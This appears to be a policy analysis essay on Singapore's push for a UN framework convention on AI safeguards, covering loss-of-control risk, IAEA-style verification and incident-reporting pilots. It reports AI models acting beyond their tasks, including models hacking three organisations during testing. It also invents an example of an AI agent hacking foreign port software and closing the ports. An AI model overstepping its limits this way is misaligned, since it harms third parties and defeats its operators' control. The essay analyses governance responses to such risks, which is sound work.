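Wong argued that common testing tools would help different countries' rules work together, because each country could trust that a system had passed a good enough test. He did not propose binding limits on AI. The final Compact also favours development, capacity building and compatible national approaches. Many other countries wanted the same things, so this doesn't show that Singapore shaped the text.

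Teo made a similar offer at the launch of the Global Dialogue. In *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025), she called AI "inherently transboundary" and said a new Singapore Digital Gateway would make the country's frameworks and playbooks available worldwide.

In Geneva in July 2026, Minister Josephine Teo presented Singapore's domestic experience as lessons for others. According to the *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (2026), she cited Singapore's guidelines and its work with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on a common method for testing generative AI. She also said much about AI's risks was still unknown, so Singapore had hosted the scientists who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

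Teo offers the UN tools that Singapore already uses, while Balakrishnan asks it for rules that Singapore cannot impose alone. States could combine the two approaches by first agreeing on how to test AI systems and later making some tests compulsory, though neither minister has set out such a sequence.

### Is the approach "UN-centred"?

Much of Singapore's practical work on AI happens outside the UN. In November 2024 it signed an AI safety agreement with Britain covering research, testing and standards. Both countries supported a network of AI safety institutes, which are publicly backed bodies that study and test advanced models. The network then had 10 countries and the European Union as members. Teo said Singapore had to move when it could because "global discussions take a lot longer", Thian reported in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*.

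Singapore also plans to work through ASEAN, which it will chair in 2027, to align the region's approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). In March 2026, Balakrishnan suggested to South Korea that the two countries help formulate global AI standards. He also told Parliament that Singapore must build "overlapping, flexible circles" of like-minded partners, and in the same speech he called ASEAN the cornerstone of foreign policy.

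"UN-centred" therefore describes where Balakrishnan thinks universal rules should come from, but it poorly describes how Singapore spends its effort. The network of safety institutes can develop tests without waiting for 193 governments. But most small states are not in the network, and if its tests became the world's standard, those states would be following rules they had no part in writing. Balakrishnan wants the UN involved to prevent that.

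## The 2026 call for a UN convention on AI safeguards

In his national statement on 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan went further than in his earlier UN speeches and raised the possibility of a treaty on AI. Garekar reported the statement at length for the Straits Times. On 25 September, Balakrishnan had discussed AI at the Asia Society in New York with its president, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd.

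### Three risks

Balakrishnan warned the General Assembly that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that rogue actors could use AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that AI could disrupt politics, society and the economy.

He was most outspoken about loss of control. According to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he said at the Asia Society that anyone, even an AI's creator, who claimed "absolute control of the kill switch" was fooling people. He added that he was not a "doomsdayer" but thought the risks were very high.

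Recent events support his concern. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. These cases show that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that they would be unable to regain it.

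At the Asia Society, Balakrishnan described the third risk more narrowly, as damage to public trust when convincing fake images and videos leave people unsure what to believe. He proposed education and continued training to address disruption at work. These are domestic measures, so the case for a convention rests mainly on weapons and loss of control.

### Why he thinks it is too late to halt AI

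Balakrishnan told the Assembly that "the genie is already out of the bottle". He said it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society he put the American lead at perhaps six months. He said China had missed an industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again".

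These are good reasons to expect that neither country will stop, but they don't show that stopping would be a mistake. The same pressures would work against binding safeguards, because a company in a race has a reason to resist a test that could delay its next release.

Balakrishnan also opposes a halt in principle. He said at the Asia Society that he was "not a believer" in one. Singapore's interests probably play a part, because a halt would delay the models it hopes to deploy.

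### The safeguards he wants

In his speech to the Assembly, Balakrishnan asked for:

- rigorous testing and evaluation before deployment;
- clear limits on what autonomous systems can do;
- mechanisms to intervene when those systems misbehave;
- shared rules that people everywhere understand in the same way, as they do traffic lights;
- human beings who ultimately remain in charge, above all of nuclear weapons.

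The reported speech leaves open who would run the tests, what result would block a release and who could order an intervention. Testing before deployment would miss some of the danger, because companies run models internally before release. Anthropic's models, for example, hacked the three organisations while the company was still testing them.

### What he said about a convention

Balakrishnan said states "must explore all options", and he named a UN framework convention on AI safeguards as one of them. Headlines made this sound firmer. The Straits Times and CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) both used "proposes", while Eco-Business' *Singapore urges UN convention on AI safeguards as global risks mount* used "urges".

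Balakrishnan asked states to consider a UN convention on AI and seemed to favour one. At the Asia Society, he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and then cited the treaties on climate change and the law of the sea as examples of difficult but necessary negotiations. A formal proposal would normally include a draft text or a resolution to open negotiations, and there is no sign that Singapore has put forward either.

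He was firmer about the need for rules in general. He said states "must collectively formulate new rules" and be ready to create new institutions "if necessary".

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, had already called for states to adopt a framework convention on AI swiftly. It also asked whether anyone should develop AI that vastly surpasses human abilities, whereas Balakrishnan assumes that development will continue.

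### How a framework convention works

In a framework convention, states first agree on a goal, general duties and institutions. They leave the most contentious details to later agreements, often called protocols, which each state can choose whether to join.

The UN's climate convention is the best-known example. In December 1990 the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate it, and governments adopted the text in May 1992. They agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, report their emissions and meet regularly, but accepted no binding targets for cutting emissions. The convention took effect in March 1994.

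Targets came later, in two very different forms:

- Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, richer countries accepted binding targets. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China had no target. It took effect in 2005.
- Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. The agreement took effect in less than a year.

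An AI convention could develop in the same way. States might first agree to supervise powerful AI systems, share information about serious incidents and meet every year. Later protocols could require tests or ban particular uses.

Unlike the Global Digital Compact, a convention would legally bind each state that ratified it, and other parties could hold that state to its obligations. It would also give negotiators a permanent forum for adding rules, whereas the future of the UN's two AI bodies depends on the 2027 review.

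One framework convention on AI already exists outside the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not create a system for testing frontier models.

### Setting standards or inspecting

Balakrishnan said that the world "may also need" an international institution for AI and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models.

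The ITU's members agree on technical standards for telecommunications and coordinate the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that the world's networks can work together. Most of the standards are voluntary, but companies follow them because equipment that doesn't work with the network is hard to sell. An AI body on this model might publish common tests or a common way for AI agents to identify themselves.

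The IAEA also publishes standards, but it has inspectors who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They visit sites, measure material, install cameras and compare what they find with each government's records. If the agency finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the Security Council. An AI body on this model might visit data centres or examine models before release.

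Balakrishnan mentioned both organisations while talking about "setting common technical standards", so his reference to the IAEA does not prove that he wants AI inspectors. The IAEA calls its inspection system "safeguards", but he used that word for safety measures in general.

A declaration led by Finland and Norway is better evidence that Singapore is open to verification. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September, five days before the speech. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signing for Singapore. The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They also asked companies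 for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluation.

Balakrishnan told the Assembly that Singapore had joined this call. Garekar described it as a call for binding international oversight, but the signatories did not ask for a treaty and committed only to exploring the idea of the new institution.

### An invented example: an AI agent stops the ports

Suppose a freight company in one country uses an AI agent to get its containers unloaded as quickly as possible. The agent finds a weakness in the software that runs several ports in another country, breaks in and moves the company's containers to the front of the queue. The changes disrupt the crane schedules, and the ports close for two days. Nobody at the company asked for this, and its government knew nothing about it.

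The table shows what each part of the UN system could require or do.

| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | States have promised to promote human oversight, but the company has no duty under it | No procedure and no penalty |
| Scientific Panel | Could warn governments about agents of this kind | Could assess published research on the case, but not demand the company's records |
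| Global Dialogue | Governments could compare their rules for AI agents | Governments could discuss the case at the next annual meeting |
| Security Council | Could debate the risk | Could investigate, or impose sanctions if it found a threat to peace, unless a permanent member used its veto |
| Convention | Could oblige governments to make companies test agents and keep a way to stop them | Could oblige the company's government to help stop the agent, share records and cooperate in an investigation |

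The last row depends on what states agreed. A convention with only general duties might require the two governments to cooperate after the closure but do nothing to prevent it. Compulsory tests for agents would probably need a protocol.

Existing international law might not help the country whose ports closed. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. The company's government could reply that it had known nothing. A convention could deal with that defence by requiring governments to supervise powerful AI agents before any harm occurs.

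The Security Council is also poorly suited to handling an accident that closes ports for two days. Balakrishnan suggested in 2025 that the Council might help coordinate responses to AI incidents, but it would be more likely to act if the two countries were already close to conflict and one suspected the other of an attack.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Nuclear inspectors can count and measure uranium. AI is harder to inspect because a model is a set of files that someone can copy quickly, and its size is a poor guide to how safely it will behave. Large training runs are easier to find, since they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But inspectors who watched data centres could miss a downloaded model, or an agent like the one in the port example, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

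The IAEA comparison also has a political weakness. IAEA inspections are most extensive in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. AI inspectors would most need access to the United States and China, which are also the countries best able to refuse it.

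Balakrishnan has given no detailed answer to these problems, and his doubts about the kill switch make them harder. An inspector cannot certify that a developer controls a model if the developer cannot guarantee it. Inspectors could still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the agreed tests, reported its incidents and gave staff a way to intervene. These checks would be useful but would fall well short of proving that a model is safe.

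### Would the United States and China join?

President Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that warnings about AI safety were a hoax. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth", AsiaOne reported. That makes American support for a convention very unlikely while he is president. Neither the United States nor China joined the Finland and Norway declaration, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

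Some AI companies disagree with the White House. The day after Trump spoke, the heads of major AI firms asked the UN for regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole". But company leaders who want rules may not want the UN to write them. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed an American-led forum without mentioning the UN. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* criticised that omission.

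Balakrishnan's reply is to begin with whatever the two powers will accept. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had just discussed AI. Balakrishnan welcomed their talks but acknowledged concerns that the resulting guardrails were thin. "You need to start somewhere," he said. Such talks could help, but they could also give both governments a reason to say they don't need a UN treaty.

The ozone treaties offer a more promising precedent than the climate convention. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries that joined restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with those that did not, which gave outsiders a reason to join. A group of countries could similarly refuse to buy AI systems that had not passed agreed tests. This would be a much bigger step for Singapore than supporting a convention, because Singapore depends on foreign models. The precedent is also imperfect because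 chemical companies could develop substitutes, while frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

### Is a treaty too slow?

If the General Assembly opened negotiations in January 2027 and they went as quickly as the climate talks did, an AI convention would take effect around April 2030. Binding limits might take years longer. States moved faster on ozone, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and binding limits in 1987, but even two years is a long time in AI.

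Supporters of a framework convention see it as a partial answer to this problem because states can add or update protocols without renegotiating the whole treaty. National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats* said such a convention could adapt to rapid changes in AI. The same article covered a call by AI experts, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments will almost certainly miss.

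Balakrishnan said that cooperation "must begin now", but did not suggest a timetable. A convention could give lasting authority to tests and reporting systems that governments had already tried, but it would come too late for the next few generations of models. Safeguards for those models would have to come from national laws or smaller agreements.

### Can there be limits without a halt?

Balakrishnan compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine. Drivers who cross borders also need shared rules, insurance and seat belts. He said rules give people the confidence to "move faster and more effectively".

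The comparison with car brakes works well for ordinary products. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy an AI system that has passed a trusted test. The comparison works less well for frontier AI, because car makers know how to build and test brakes, while Balakrishnan himself doubts that anyone fully controls an AI kill switch. If nobody can build reliable safeguards, the obvious precaution is to develop frontier AI more slowly.

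Balakrishnan could reasonably answer that governments should start with tests and limits, because even imperfect controls would prevent more accidents than a slowdown that nobody followed. But a test must sometimes stop a release to be effective, and if every new model failed, the rule would amount to a temporary halt. He has not said whether he would accept that result.

### What governments did next

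Singapore's next initiative was an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, which Wong proposed to leaders on 28 October at an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Two days before Balakrishnan's speech, Tan Kiat How, a junior digital minister, had already named evaluation and incident reporting as areas where countries could agree (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

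Countries in the pilot would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wanted to test this on a small scale before considering "a wider framework". He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. If port staff in the invented example had caught the agent before any cranes stopped, existing rules might not have required a report, but other ports could still have learned from the incident.

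The pilot would be quicker to start than a treaty, and negotiators could learn from it which duties are practical. But a voluntary scheme among governments cannot make developers disclose how their models fail, and developers know the most about this, as Wong pointed out. Accident investigations in international aviation are backed by a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944.

On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, also known as the Paris Declaration. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. The developers among them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to keeping the ability to shut down models, even during training and internal use, a period that testing before deployment can miss.

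Singapore is not among the listed signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so Singapore may have joined since. Its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because 14 of the other 19 countries that first signed the Finland and Norway declaration, including Germany and Australia, were also missing.

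In a July speech published by the United Nations, Guterres had already asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify risks". States could agree on these in a treaty or in another voluntary agreement, which would be much easier to finish. Guterres cannot open treaty negotiations himself, so member states would have to do it.

Few governments have publicly taken up the idea of a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a common international legal framework for AI in his own speech to the Assembly in September, which is close to what Balakrishnan suggested. No government appears to have endorsed or rejected Balakrishnan's proposed convention by name, and the Paris signatories did not mention a UN treaty.
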